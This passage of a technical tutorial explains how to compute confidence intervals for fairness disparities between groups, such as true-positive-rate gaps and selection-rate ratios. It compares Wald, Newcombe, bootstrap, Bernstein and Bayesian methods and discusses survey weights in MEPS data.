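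The bootstrap can miss this problem. Lum and colleagues drew new samples with replacement within each group, recalculated the variance each time, and took the middle 95% of the results as the interval (a *percentile* bootstrap). The intervals were too high even with the correction applied to every resample.

The reason is that resampling adds noise to rates that are already noisy. Let μ be a group's true rate, Y the rate measured on its n people, and Y* the rate in a resample. Y differs from μ by sampling error, and Y* differs from Y by a further error of about the same size. The variance of Y* is the sum of the two parts:

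variance of Y* = average of Y(1 − Y)/n + variance of Y

The second part is μ(1 − μ)/n. The first is slightly smaller, μ(1 − μ)/n × (1 − 1/n), because the error in Y lowers Y(1 − Y) on average. Together they give

variance of Y* = 2μ(1 − μ)/n − μ(1 − μ)/n²

The single correction subtracts only about half of this. The *double correction* subtracts all of it, with Y* in place of the unknown μ:

double-corrected variance = variance of the groups' Y* − average over groups of [2Y*(1 − Y*)/n − Y*(1 − Y*)/n²]

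Lum and colleagues simulated 5,000 people in 100 groups to check the coverage of nominal 95% intervals. The groups had either 50 people each or between 10 and 90. The groups' true rates were either all 0.8 or spread evenly from 0.1 to 0.9.

| Group sizes | True rates | Uncorrected | Corrected once | Corrected twice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equal | Equal | 0% | 0% | 99.7% |
| Unequal | Equal | 0% | 0% | 99.3% |
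| Equal | Spread | 15.4% | 67.6% | 94.9% |
| Unequal | Spread | 10.4% | 60.4% | 93.0% |

The uncorrected intervals can usually miss the true variance even when the real differences are large. With spread rates and equal group sizes, the true variance is 0.055 and the average squared standard error is about 0.004, yet only 15% of the intervals contain the true value. With equal rates, the doubly corrected intervals exceed 95% coverage partly because the true variance is zero and the estimate cannot fall below zero, so the intervals can miss only by being too high.

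### A different conclusion on the Adult data

The correction changed a result on the Adult income dataset. Lum and colleagues trained a classifier on 70% of the data and measured how its TPR varied across five racial groups and eight age groups in the rest. The uncorrected intervals for the variance excluded zero for both race and age, which would suggest clear disparities. The doubly corrected intervals included zero in both cases. (The sentence that states this conclusion refers to false positives, apparently by mistake, since the discussion is about TPRs.)

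Very small groups probably contributed much of the noise. People over 85 made up 0.1% of the test set, or about 15 people. If four of them had high incomes, the squared standard error of that group's TPR could be as high as 0.06. This one group could then add up to 0.008 to the measured variance across the eight age groups, as much as real differences with a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points would add. But an interval that includes zero does not show that the TPRs are equal, because with groups this small the data could hardly rule out equality unless the differences were large.

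The double correction applies only to the variance. The bias of a maximum gap depends on the unknown true rates, so there is no fixed amount to subtract. The variance has drawbacks too, since it is in squared units and gives a group of 15 people the same weight as one of 4,000. The formula Y(1 − Y)/n also gives a standard error of zero when a group's measured rate is 0 or 1, which happens often in tiny groups.

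### Intervals for absolute gaps

Fang and Santos (2014), in *Inference on Directionally Differentiable Functions*, explain that if the underlying estimates are approximately normal in large samples, the ordinary bootstrap is valid for a function of them only where the function is differentiable, so it fails at kinks. Their examples include the absolute value of a mean, which has a kink at zero, and the larger of two means, which has a kink where the means are equal.

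In the invented example, a percentile interval for the absolute TPR gap would exclude zero regardless of the data, because almost every resample gives a positive gap. Even if the two measured TPRs were identical, the interval would run from about 0.001 to 0.100. With two groups, bootstrapping the signed gap avoids this problem because the signed gap has no kink at zero.

The ordinary bootstrap works for an absolute gap well away from zero. *Testing the Fairness-Accuracy Improvability of Algorithms* (2024) relies on this because its fairness test needs to be accurate only when the true gap is positive. In a small sample, though, a positive gap can still be too close to zero, where the absolute value has its kink. With the example's standard error of 0.045, this is a concern for true gaps of up to about 0.09.

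Fang and Santos propose a different resampling method that estimates how the function responds to small changes and combines this with the bootstrap. Ceross and Zhu tested a numerical version of this idea along with several other intervals. They used their example of the old and new models, averaged over ten reporting periods, and simulated 2,000 audits:

| Type of 95% interval | Coverage |
| --- | --- |
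| Percentile bootstrap | 12% |
| Numerical version of the alternative method | 53% |
| Basic bootstrap with smaller resamples | 59% |
| Basic bootstrap (the percentile interval reflected around the estimate) | 69% |
| Exact intervals for each rate, combined | 100% |

The combined exact intervals were so wide that they never showed an increase of more than 0.005, although the true increase was 0.05. The ranking also varies between settings. In an example with small groups and no true gap in either model, the percentile intervals always contained the true value, while the numerical method's intervals did so 89% of the time.

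*An intersectional framework for counterfactual fairness in risk prediction* (Wastvedt et al., 2022) develops a rescaled method for combinations of absolute error-rate differences. Its results also show that intervals of the same length can have different coverage.

*Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) points out a separate problem with very small groups, which is that many resamples may contain no predicted positives. The disparity is then undefined or takes only a few possible values, so the resulting intervals are off-center and too narrow.

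### Simultaneous intervals over many groups

*Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (Cherian and Candès, 2023) constructs intervals for the groups' disparities that, with a chosen probability, all contain the true values. When they do, the largest true disparity cannot exceed the largest absolute value in any of the intervals. This gives a valid bound on the largest gap without bootstrapping that gap itself.

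Their method compares each group's rate with a target, such as the rate for everyone. In each bootstrap resample, it measures how far each group's disparity has moved from its original estimate, rescales these movements for group size, and records the largest. The 95th percentile of these maximums sets the width of all the intervals. This bootstraps the largest *error*, which is centered correctly, whereas an ordinary bootstrap of the largest gap starts from estimates that noise has already spread apart.

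Without rescaling, the intervals for small groups would be too wide to be useful. For groups above a minimum size that the user sets, the rescaled widths are roughly proportional to one over the square root of the number of people in the group.

The guarantee holds only in large samples. In simulations with a nominal coverage of 90%, the bounds' actual coverage was 81% to 87% with 100 to 400 people, and 88% to 91% with 1,600. Each figure comes from 200 repetitions, so its standard error is two or three percentage points.

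Cherian and Candès applied the method to COMPAS, a score that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. They computed simultaneous 90% intervals for the difference in precision between White defendants and each subgroup defined by race, sex and age. The results supported equal precision for several African-American subgroups but not all.

For equalized odds, they suggest auditing the TPRs and FPRs separately and allowing each audit half of the total error rate. With the two groups in the invented example, each gap gets a 97.5% interval. The interval runs from just above zero to 0.20 for the TPR gap and from −0.01 to 0.04 for the FPR gap, so the larger of the two absolute gaps is at most 0.20 with 95% confidence.

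With the same kind of adjustment, adding a third group widens the confidence intervals. If Group B is again split into two groups with 105 high users each, and the 5% error rate is divided among the three pairs, the intervals for the TPR gaps extend 0.14 to 0.16 on either side of the estimate. With only two groups, the ordinary 95% interval extends 0.09.

*The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues, 2024) proposes dropping gaps when groups are very small and instead using a confidence limit for each group to check whether the model performs well enough for all of them. Its "pessimist's" measure is the lowest of the groups' lower limits, and its "optimist's" measure is the lowest of their upper limits.

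For the TPRs in the invented example, these are 0.34 and 0.46. The data support the claim that the classifier finds at least 34% of high users in each group, and they do not rule out 46%. Himmelreich and colleagues leave multiple testing aside. Multiple testing is a problem for the optimist's measure, because with many groups at least one upper limit is likely to be too low by chance. It does not weaken the pessimist's claim, because that claim requires every group to pass its own test.

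## Computing a confidence interval for one disparity

A confidence interval for a disparity between two groups can be computed from just four counts. For the TPR gap in the invented example, the classifier correctly identifies 150 of 300 high users in Group A and 84 of 210 in Group B. Most methods give almost the same interval for counts of this size, but they differ when each group has only ten high users, and some can then give an interval of zero width.

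In the formulas below, n is the number of people in a rate's denominator, x is the number of them with the outcome (here, the high users the classifier finds), p is x/n, and d is the signed gap p_A − p_B. All the methods treat the classifier as fixed and people as independent and equally weighted.

### The Wald interval

The Wald interval, named after the statistician Abraham Wald, is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors:

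95% Wald interval = d ± 1.96 × √( p_A(1 − p_A)/n_A + p_B(1 − p_B)/n_B )

In the example, the interval is 0.10 ± 0.087, or 0.013 to 0.187. It excludes zero, so a test at the 5% level would reject equal TPRs. But the true gap could be close to zero or almost twice the measured one.

The formula approximates the gap as normally distributed, although counts are whole numbers and their distribution is skewed when a rate is near 0 or 1. It also estimates the standard error from the measured rates, which fails badly at those extremes. If a classifier finds none of the ten high users in a group, p(1 − p) is zero and the group appears to contribute no uncertainty. If it finds none in either group, the interval runs from 0 to 0.

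Agresti and Caffo (2000), in *Simple and Effective Confidence Intervals for Proportions and Differences of Proportions*, proposed correcting the Wald interval by adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to each group before applying the formula. In the example, the rates become 151/302 and 85/212, and the interval is 0.012 to 0.186. The reported gap is still 0.10 because the added counts are used only to compute the interval.

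For a single rate, the usual version adds four imaginary people instead of two. *Extended sample size calculations for evaluation of prediction models* suggests this version for a model's sensitivity, the medical name for the TPR. Kahouadji (2025), in *A Comprehensive Comparison of the Wald, Wilson, and adjusted Wilson Confidence Intervals*, finds that adding four works best for 95% intervals, three for 90%, and six for 99%.

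### Newcombe's interval

Newcombe's method starts with a separate *Wilson interval* for each group. This interval contains every possible true rate that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the measured rate, where the standard error comes from the possible true rate and not from the measured one. Solving for the two ends gives, with z = 1.96,

Wilson limits = [ p + z²/(2n) ± z√( p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²) ) ] / (1 + z²/n)

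The limits are always between 0 and 1, and the interval has a positive width even when p is 0 or 1. The interval is 0.444 to 0.556 for Group A and 0.336 to 0.467 for Group B.

The next step combines the two intervals. The gap is smallest when Group A's true rate is low and Group B's is high, so the lower limit uses the distance from p_A down to its lower limit l_A and from p_B up to its upper limit u_B. The upper limit uses the other two distances:

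lower limit = d − √( (p_A − l_A)² + (u_B − p_B)² )

upper limit = d + √( (u_A − p_A)² + (p_B − l_B)² )

In the example, the interval runs from 0.012 to 0.185. The textbook appendix *Confidence intervals* points out that putting Wald limits into these two formulas gives the Wald interval. Newcombe's interval therefore differs from Wald's only in the intervals it uses for the separate groups. It is still an approximation, and its coverage can be too low in small groups with extreme rates.

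### Intervals for a ratio

A ratio cannot fall below zero but has no upper limit, so its sampling distribution is skewed to the right. Its logarithm is closer to normal. The usual method, often called the Katz interval, computes the interval for the logarithm and then converts the ends back:

log r ± 1.96 × √( 1/x_A − 1/n_A + 1/x_B − 1/n_B )

The ratio of Group B's selection rate to Group A's, r, is 0.533, and the square root is 0.097. Dividing and multiplying 0.533 by e^0.189 gives an interval of 0.44 to 0.64. The ratio of TPRs is 0.80, with an interval of 0.65 to 0.98.

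Besse, del Barrio and colleagues (2018), in *Confidence Intervals for Testing Disparate Impact in Fair Learning*, use the same standard error without the logarithm. They prove that the measured ratio of selection rates is approximately normal in large samples, by applying the delta method to four averages: the shares of people who are in each group, and the shares who are in each group and selected. Their result is a matrix expression. Multiplied out, it gives the usual delta-method standard error of a ratio, which is r times the square root above. Their interval is r plus or minus 1.96 of these standard errors, or 0.43 to 0.63 in the example. (For the ratio of TPRs, two of the covariances in the matrix they print are wrong. Using the matrix as printed would widen the example's interval by about 9%.)

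The two intervals converge as the counts grow, but the symmetric one depends on which group's rate is the numerator, and it can include negative ratios. Dividing Group A's selection rate by Group B's and then inverting the limits gives 0.45 to 0.66 instead of 0.43 to 0.63. If a classifier finds five of ten high users in one group and two of ten in the other, the ratio is 0.4 and the symmetric interval starts at −0.15, while the log interval runs from 0.10 to 1.60.

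The log interval is undefined if either x is zero. Adding half a success to each group avoids this, but the interval may then exclude the measured ratio. The *Koopman interval* is a better solution. It applies Wilson's idea to ratios, keeping every ratio that a test based on the hypothesized value would not reject. Computing it requires software or an iterative calculation.

Besse and colleagues give examples in which the confidence interval changes the conclusion. In the German Credit data, the rate of good credit outcomes for one origin group was 0.77 times that of the other, below the 0.8 threshold of the US "four-fifths rule" for discrimination in hiring. The interval ran from 0.68 to 0.87, so they concluded that the data did not establish a violation, though the data did not establish compliance either. The formal test in their paper takes a ratio at or below the threshold as its null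 hypothesis, so a classifier passes only if there is evidence of a higher ratio.

On the Adult data, a logistic regression with sex as an input had a ratio of women's to men's selection rates of 0.25 (interval 0.21 to 0.30). Without sex as an input, the ratio was 0.27 (0.23 to 0.31). The change was reported as insignificant because the intervals overlap. Checking for overlap is a weak test when both models are evaluated on the same people, because it ignores how often the models agree.

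### The bootstrap within groups

To bootstrap the TPR gap, one draws 300 people with replacement from Group A's high users and 210 from Group B's, then computes the difference in TPR between the two samples. Repeating this a few thousand times gives the percentile interval. Resampling within groups keeps both TPR denominators fixed, so every resample includes both groups.

Simulation is unnecessary for a simple rate. The number of found users in a resample of Group A follows a binomial distribution with 300 draws and a probability of 0.50, and the number for Group B is also binomial. The resampled gaps therefore have exactly the Wald standard error. In the example, the percentile interval is 0.01 to 0.19, like the other intervals.

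Besse, del Barrio and colleagues (2020), in *A survey of bias in Machine Learning*, also found that the formula and the bootstrap agree closely, in their case for a ratio on the Adult data. Their formula gave an interval of 0.349 to 0.384, and 1,000 bootstrap samples gave 0.349 to 0.385. They recommend the formula because it is faster. With few people the formula is only approximate, because their theorem establishes normality only in the limit of large samples, although they write that it does not rely on a Gaussian approximation.

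The bootstrap is more useful for measures without a convenient formula, such as a difference in balanced accuracy. For these, one resamples all of a group's members, keeping each person's label and prediction together. But the bootstrap fails in the same cases as the Wald interval. If the classifier misses all ten of a group's high users, every high user in every resample is also missed, so the interval for the group's TPR has zero width.

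### Bernstein bounds

The methods so far are approximations. *Is Your Classifier Actually Biased?* (Ethayarajh, 2020) instead uses Bernstein's inequality, which limits how far an average is likely to be from its true value. This limit holds at any sample size, as long as each person's contribution to the average is bounded.

The method gives each person a score. For the TPR gap, a high user whom the classifier finds scores 1 divided by their group's share of high users, with a minus sign in Group B. A missed high user scores 0. In the example the scores are 1.70 in Group A and −2.43 in Group B, and their average over all 510 high users is the gap of 0.10. The interval extends t on either side, where

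t = [ b + √(b² + 8nσ²L) ] / (2n), with b = 2CL/(3γ) and L = −log(0.025) = 3.69

σ² is the variance of one score, C is the largest possible loss on a prediction (1 here), and γ is a lower bound on the smaller group's share. With n = 510, γ = 0.41 and σ² = 1.81, t is 0.17, so the interval runs from −0.07 to 0.27. It is almost twice as wide as the Wald interval and includes zero.

Part of the extra width comes from requiring a guarantee that holds for any distribution, which raises the multiplier from 1.96 to about 2.72. The rest comes from the variance of the scores, which includes chance variation in how many people from each group enter the sample. Subtracting one group's average from the other's largely cancels this variation. The width also depends on the arbitrary choice of whether the scores count found or missed users. Counting missed users instead of found ones changes only the sign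 of the gap, but it raises t to 0.19.

The guarantee requires γ and σ² to be known in advance. Estimating σ² from the test set, as in this calculation, weakens the guarantee. A researcher can instead use the largest possible variance, (C/γ)², but t then rises to 0.30.

Ethayarajh tested the intervals on MNLI, a dataset for judging whether one sentence follows from another. The groups were ten genres of text, and the disparity was the difference in how often human annotators disagreed with the accepted label. With samples of only 100 examples, the 95% intervals contained the true value in all 20 runs for each genre. Containing it every time, rather than about 95% of the time, suggests that the intervals are wider than necessary.

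Ethayarajh concludes that most datasets for measuring bias in language processing are too small, using a calculation that assumes the maximum variance. For a system that is 5 percentage points more accurate on sentences with stereotypical gender roles, the paper calculates that showing the difference with 95% confidence takes 11,903 sentences. WinoBias, the largest suitable dataset at the time, has 3,160. But the variance would be that high only if the system got nearly every sentence wrong. With error rates of 25% and 30%, the Bernstein formula gives about 3,300 sentences and the Wald formula about 1,200.

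### Credible intervals from a Dirichlet-multinomial model

A Bayesian analysis starts with a *prior*, a probability distribution over the possible true rates, and updates it with the data to get a *posterior*. A 95% *credible interval* contains 95% of the posterior probability. Its coverage is often close to 95%, but isn't guaranteed to be.

For the TPR gap, the model sorts all high users into four cells: found or missed, in Group A or Group B. The multinomial distribution describes the counts in the cells, and a Dirichlet distribution describes what is known about their true shares. The calculation has four steps:

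1. Choose a prior weight for each cell. The *flat prior* gives each a weight of 1.
2. Add the observed counts, which gives weights of 151, 151, 85 and 127 in the example.
3. Draw many sets of four shares from the Dirichlet distribution with these weights, and compute the TPR gap for each set.
4. Take the middle 95% of the gaps.

The resulting interval is 0.012 to 0.185. By a property of the Dirichlet distribution, the two groups' TPRs are independent in the posterior and each follows a beta distribution. The flat prior therefore makes every TPR from 0 to 1 equally likely in each group. The mean of each posterior is (x + 1)/(n + 2), the same adjusted rate that Agresti and Caffo use.

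### The same calculation with ten high users per group

Suppose the test set has only ten high users in each group, and the classifier finds five in Group A and four in Group B. The TPRs are still 0.50 and 0.40. The last column shows the intervals if the classifier finds no high users in either group.

| Method | 150 of 300 and 84 of 210 | 5 of 10 and 4 of 10 | 0 of 10 in both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
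| Wald | 0.01 to 0.19 | −0.33 to 0.53 | 0 to 0 |
| Agresti–Caffo | 0.01 to 0.19 | −0.31 to 0.48 | −0.22 to 0.22 |
| Newcombe | 0.01 to 0.19 | −0.29 to 0.45 | −0.28 to 0.28 |
| Bootstrap, percentile | 0.01 to 0.19 | −0.30 to 0.50 | 0 to 0 |
| Bernstein, estimated variance | −0.07 to 0.27 | −0.84 to 1 | −0.25 to 0.25 |
| Flat prior | 0.01 to 0.19 | −0.30 to 0.46 | −0.23 to 0.23 |

No method gives a useful interval in the middle column. Every interval there includes large gaps in both directions, and the Bernstein interval covers most of the possible range from −1 to 1. The bootstrap limits are round numbers because a gap between two groups of ten can only change in steps of 0.1.

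The Wald interval is the widest of the five approximate intervals in the middle column, but its coverage is poor. If the true TPRs are 0.50 and 0.40, its exact coverage, calculated over all 121 possible pairs of counts, is 91.0%, compared with 95.6% for Newcombe's interval and 95.8% for Agresti and Caffo's. The Wald interval's coverage is low because the interval becomes too narrow when the measured rates happen to be close to 0 or 1.

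In the last column, the Wald and bootstrap intervals have zero width, even though they are based on only 20 people. If the scores count found users, the estimated variance is zero, and the Bernstein interval looks reasonable only because its formula has a term that does not depend on the variance. If the scores count missed users, the Bernstein interval covers the whole range from −1 to 1.

The ratio of TPRs in the middle column is 0.80. The interval computed on the log scale runs from 0.30 to 2.13, and the symmetric interval runs from 0.02 to 1.58.

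### Published comparisons of coverage

Agresti and Caffo calculated coverage for many pairs of true rates, drawn evenly from 0 to 1. Their figures for nominal 95% intervals are:

| Method | Mean coverage, 10 per group | Mean coverage, 30 and 10 | Mean coverage, 30 per group | Pairs with coverage below 93%, 10 per group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wald | 89.1% | 89.5% | 93.3% | 88% |
| Agresti–Caffo | 96.0% | 95.9% | 95.4% | 1% |
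| Newcombe | 95.4% | 95.0% | 95.0% | 7% |
| Flat prior, normal approximation | 95.2% | 95.2% | 95.1% | 5% |

Adding 20 people to one group barely improves the Wald interval, because most of the error still comes from the smaller group. Newcombe's interval is slightly shorter than Agresti and Caffo's, but its lowest coverage in 10,000 random settings with 10 to 30 people per group was 86%, compared with 92% for theirs. Its coverage was low mainly when the true gap was close to 1 or −1, which would be unusual in a fairness experiment.

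Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2011), in *Recommended confidence intervals for two independent binomial proportions*, found that the Wald interval's coverage is 92% to 94% in most situations with 10 people per group, and that it generally needs about 100 per group to come close to 95%. The 92% to 94% figure is higher than Agresti and Caffo's average, which includes many pairs with a rate near 0 or 1, where the Wald interval performs worst. When both rates are near 0 or 1, Agresti and Caffo's interval is acceptable from about 30 people per group and Newcombe's from about 40.

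For a TPR gap, these numbers refer to actual positives. If 17% of a group has high use, the group needs almost 600 people to include 100 positives. The example's groups are that large, but a racial group divided further by age and sex often would not be.

Other studies broadly agree. Newcombe compared eleven methods on samples of 5 to 50, and his method had better coverage than any of the simple ones, according to *Statistical Methods in Recent HIV Noninferiority Trials*. Zhang, Gutiérrez Rojas and Cepeda Cuervo found in *Confidence and Credibility Intervals for the Difference of Two Proportions* that Bayesian intervals had the best coverage. Krishnamoorthy and Zhang (2015) found Newcombe's interval comparable in coverage and precision to two more complex methods.

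With larger samples, the choice of interval method rarely matters. *Confidence interval of risk difference by different statistical methods* applies five methods to trials that tested whether an antibiotic was not much worse than an alternative. The median width was 13.0 percentage points for the Wald interval and 13.6 for Newcombe's. The antibiotic was found to be not much worse in 170 of 216 cases with the Wald interval and in 165 with Newcombe's.

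For ratios, Fagerland and colleagues found that the Koopman interval was almost always the best approximate interval, even in small samples, although its coverage can be too low when the rates are small and the groups differ in size. They found that the log interval's coverage is usually above 95%, whereas an earlier study by Price and Bonett found coverage far below 95%. The results probably differ because of samples with no successes in one group, for which the log interval does not exist. Fagerland and colleagues assigned these samples an interval from zero to infinity, which always contains the true ratio. When they excluded these samples, their results were similar to Price and Bonett's.

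### A test that switches method in small groups

*Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara et al., NeurIPS 2025) combines a Wald test for large groups with a Bayesian test for small ones. It mainly covers *statistical parity*, also called demographic parity, and compares each group's selection rate with that of everyone outside the group.

For their central limit theorem, they sort the test set into four cells by whether each person was selected and whether that person is in the group. They represent each person by four numbers, with a 1 for the person's cell and 0 for the others. Averaging these numbers over all people gives the cell shares, which are approximately normal in large samples. The selection-rate gap is a smooth function of the shares, so the delta method gives its variance as VᵀΣV/n, where V is the gradient of that function, Σ is the covariance matrix of one person's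 four numbers, and n is the number of people in the test set.

This multiplies out to the ordinary Wald variance. In the invented example, it gives a selection-rate gap of 0.082 ± 0.025. The theorem adds generality, since a second version covers any smooth function of cell shares, including the TPR gap and Besse and colleagues' ratio.

The Bayesian test uses the flat-prior interval and rejects equal rates if zero lies outside it. The Wald test applies if the smallest of the four cells contains at least 30 people, and the Bayesian test applies otherwise. For the example's TPR gap, the smallest cell is the 84 high users found in Group B, so the Wald test applies. If the classifier found 190 of Group B's 210 high users, the "missed" cell would contain only 20 people and the Bayesian test would apply, even though the group is the same size.

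Thirty is a common rule of thumb, and Ferrara and colleagues checked it on the Adult data. They counted how many violations the procedure found over all subgroups and 20 random splits of the data:

| Smallest cell required for the Wald test | Violations found |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 1,159 |
| 2 | 1,144 |
| 5 | 1,118 |
| 10 | 1,098 |
| 20 to 40 | 1,097 |
| 50 to 1,000 | 1,096 to 1,098 |

The extra violations at low settings fit the Wald interval's known overconfidence. From 10 upward, the setting makes almost no difference. At 1,000, the Bayesian test handles many more subgroups and the total is the same, so one could use that test throughout. But the stable count doesn't show that the intervals have the right coverage, because nobody knows which subgroups in the Adult data truly have unequal rates. The paper describes the Bayesian intervals as calibrated at any sample size but includes no simulation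 of their coverage. Agresti and Caffo's results for the similar flat-prior interval are better evidence of coverage.

In their main experiments, Ferrara and colleagues compared this procedure with the common rule of reporting a violation whenever the measured gap exceeds 0.1. They trained a classifier on Adult and on COMPAS, with 20 random splits of each dataset and two thirds of the data used for training. They tested groups defined by race, age, sex and combinations of these.

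For one small group in COMPAS, the 0.1 rule flagged a violation in roughly half the splits, while the test found none in any. For one large group in Adult, the test detected a gap smaller than 0.1, which the rule did not flag. Multiplying the gap by the group's share of the population gives another measure, but no single cutoff on it reproduced the test's decisions.

These results establish that the two kinds of rule disagree. They cannot establish which is right, since the test itself defines what counts as a violation. The consistent verdict for the small COMPAS group is also less reassuring than it seems, because a very wide interval will include zero in almost any split. (If a tenth of the population is selected, a group needs at least 35 members before the test can find it disadvantaged at all.)

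In further experiments on equal opportunity, the intervals were wider than for selection rates, as one would expect when only actual positives count.

### What a flat prior does to a tiny group

The flat prior adds the equivalent of one selected and one unselected person to each group. This hardly affects a group of 200, but it can outweigh the data in a group of two. Ferrara and colleagues give 95% intervals for the selection-rate gap in several Adult subgroups, including these:

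| Subgroup | People | Wald | Bootstrap | Flat prior |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Girls under 18, race "Other" | 2 | −0.204 to −0.192 | −0.204 to −0.192 | −0.190 to 0.488 |
| Asian or Pacific Islander men over 65 | 12 | −0.271 to 0.041 | −0.203 to 0.073 | −0.176 to 0.176 |
| White women over 65 | 210 | −0.182 to −0.123 | −0.178 to −0.118 | −0.174 to −0.115 |
| Black people | 1,522 | −0.130 to −0.097 | −0.130 to −0.098 | −0.127 to −0.097 |

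The classifier selected neither of the two girls and about 20% of everyone else, so the measured gap is −0.198. The Wald interval for this gap is far too narrow because the formula assigns no uncertainty to the girls' rate of zero.

The flat-prior interval is suitably wide, but it does not contain the measured gap. The two imaginary people raise the girls' estimated selection rate to one in four, which is higher than everyone else's, so the estimated gap moves from −0.20 to about +0.05. The interval also leaves out the lowest 2.5% of the posterior, and so excludes a rate of exactly zero. An interval of the most probable values would include it. Newcombe's method gives about −0.20 to 0.46, which is almost as wide and contains the measured gap.

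A flat prior pulls each group's rate toward 0.5, and pulls small groups much more than large ones, so the direction of its effect depends on the task. When most people are not selected, as in Adult or MEPS, it makes tiny groups look better treated than their observed rates would. It has little effect on the estimated gap when rates are close to 0.5.

Ferrara and colleagues also tried priors based on the training data. For the two girls, the weakest of these gave an interval of −0.240 to 0.014, which contains the measured gap. But its lower limit is below −0.20, the lowest gap possible with a comparison rate of 20%. This is probably because the prior uses the true labels in the training data, about 24% of which are positive, while the gap is calculated from the classifier's predictions. A prior based on the classifier's selection rates in similar groups would avoid this mismatch.

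### Choosing an interval

| Situation | Suitable interval | Limitation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Difference, at least 100 people in each denominator, rates not near 0 or 1 | Wald | Too narrow outside these conditions |
| Difference, smaller denominators | Newcombe or Agresti–Caffo | Coverage can be too high when both rates are near 0 or 1 |
| Ratio, no small counts | Log-scale | Does not exist if either group has no successes |
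| Ratio, small counts | Koopman | Coverage can be too low for small rates in unequal groups |
| Measure without a simple formula | Bootstrap within groups | Unreliable if any count is close to zero |
| Useful earlier data on the same rates | Dirichlet-multinomial | The prior can dominate in tiny groups |
| Guaranteed coverage, variance limit known in advance | Bernstein | Often about twice as wide as necessary, or more |

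Newcombe's interval is a good default for a single difference such as a TPR gap. It matches the Wald interval when the counts are large and remains sensible when they are small, so a researcher can use it for every group without choosing a cutoff for switching methods.

If the counts are tiny and coverage must not fall below 95%, an exact interval is usually better than a Bernstein bound. Exact intervals use binomial probabilities instead of a normal approximation. Fagerland and colleagues found that Agresti and Min's version performed best for differences in small samples, particularly when rates were near 0 or 1. One of their examples is a medical trial in which 7 of 34 children survived in one group and 1 of 34 in the other. Agresti and Min's interval for the difference in survival rates ran from 0.024 to 0.35, compared with 0.019 to 0.34 for Newcombe's interval.

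## Survey weights, households and strata

The intervals in the previous section assume that people are independent and equally weighted. But MEPS samples whole households from a limited number of places, and some kinds of household are more likely to be selected than others. If this design raises the variance of the TPR gap by 50%, the interval in the invented example widens from 0.10 ± 0.087 to 0.10 ± 0.107, which includes zero.

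### How people get into the file

MEPS takes its households from the National Health Interview Survey (NHIS) and inherits its design. Chowdhury, Machlin and Gwet (2019), in *Sample Designs of the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey Household Component*, describe the stages for the panels in the benchmark. The NHIS first divided the country into areas, each a metropolitan area or one or more counties. It included the largest areas automatically, grouped the others into *strata*, and sampled areas from the strata, which gave 428 areas in total. Within these areas, it sampled clusters of neighboring homes. MEPS used 183 of the 428 areas from 2007 to 2016. Panels 19, 20 and 21 all come from this same set, so testing a Panel 19 model on Panel 21 tests it on new people from the same areas.

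MEPS then took every available household with an Asian, Hispanic or Black member, but only some of the others. For Panel 19, it took 66% of the other households that had completed the NHIS interview and 42% of those that had completed only part of it. As a result, 58% of the 9,700 selected households had an Asian, Hispanic or Black member. In 2015, the panel had 15,730 respondents in 5,929 households, an average of 2.7 per household.

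AHRQ gives each respondent a *survey weight*, roughly the number of people in the population whom that respondent represents. It starts from the inverse of the household's chance of selection, then adjusts for households that refused, for people who dropped out, and for known population totals. These adjustments matter because the overall response rate in 2015 was only 48%. (AIF360's version of Panel 19 has 15,830 rows, 100 more than AHRQ's count of respondents, so it probably includes some people with a weight of zero.)

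### Two target populations

A researcher can estimate two different disparities from these data. Counting each test person once estimates the disparity among people like those in the file, where minority households are more common than in the country as a whole. Using the weights estimates the disparity in the US civilian population outside institutions such as prisons and nursing homes. The weighted version of a group's TPR is

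weighted TPR = total weight of the high users the classifier finds / total weight of all high users

Wadekar and Reiter (2023), in *Evaluating Binary Outcome Classifiers Estimated from Survey Data*, tested this formula using 116,761 respondents to a national drug survey as the full population. They drew 500 samples of 10,000 people, in which those over 65 were about four times as likely to appear as adults under 50. They trained classifiers on 80% of each sample to predict illicit drug use. For logistic regression, the true TPR averaged 0.477, the weighted estimate 0.478 and the unweighted estimate 0.426. The unweighted estimate was too low, probably because the classifier missed a larger share of drug users among older people, who were overrepresented in the samples. For a random forest, weighting removed about three quarters of the error.

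Weighting lowered the estimated TPR from 0.71 to 0.63 on the drug survey, but only raised it from 0.66 to 0.67 on a mental health survey. Wadekar and Reiter attribute the difference to the weights, which varied more in the drug survey. Their coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) was 1.09 in the drug survey and 0.52 in the mental health survey.

However, unequal weights change a group's TPR only if they are related to whether the classifier finds the group's high users. If everyone in a group has the same weight, that weight cancels from the formula, so oversampling a whole racial group does not distort that group's TPR. Oversampling still distorts accuracy over the whole test set, because that figure mixes the groups.

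AIF360's non-White group combines several racial and ethnic groups, whose weights can differ. Suppose that half of Group A's 300 high users come from an oversampled subgroup, and the classifier finds 66 of these 150 and 84 of the other 150, who each have twice the weight. The unweighted TPR is still 0.50, but the weighted TPR is (66 + 2 × 84) / (150 + 2 × 150) = 0.52. If weights are equal within Group B, the gap rises from 0.10 to 0.12.

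There is little direct evidence on how ignoring survey design affects fairness estimates. *Survey-aware Machine Learning* (Oh, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) warns that a model tested without weights on a survey that oversamples minorities could look fair while performing badly for the majority. Oversampling whole groups could not cause this on its own, because it leaves each group's error rates unchanged. The paper's experiments predict diabetes in NHANES, another federal health survey, and measure overall performance, not disparities. One model's AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random person with diabetes above a random person without it, was 0.743 unweighted and 0.775 weighted. The paper stresses that neither figure is wrong, because they describe different populations.

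### Design effects

The *design effect* is the variance of an estimate under the survey's design divided by the variance it would have under a simple random sample of the same size. The standard error grows with the square root of the design effect, so a value of 1.5 makes a confidence interval 22% wider.

Chowdhury and colleagues report that MEPS design effects from 2014 to 2016 were 2.2 to 2.8 for mean spending per person and 4.1 to 5.2 for the share of people under 65 with insurance. The insurance values are probably higher because family members often share a plan. Both ranges come from full annual files of about 33,000 people, so neither applies to a TPR measured on a small test set.

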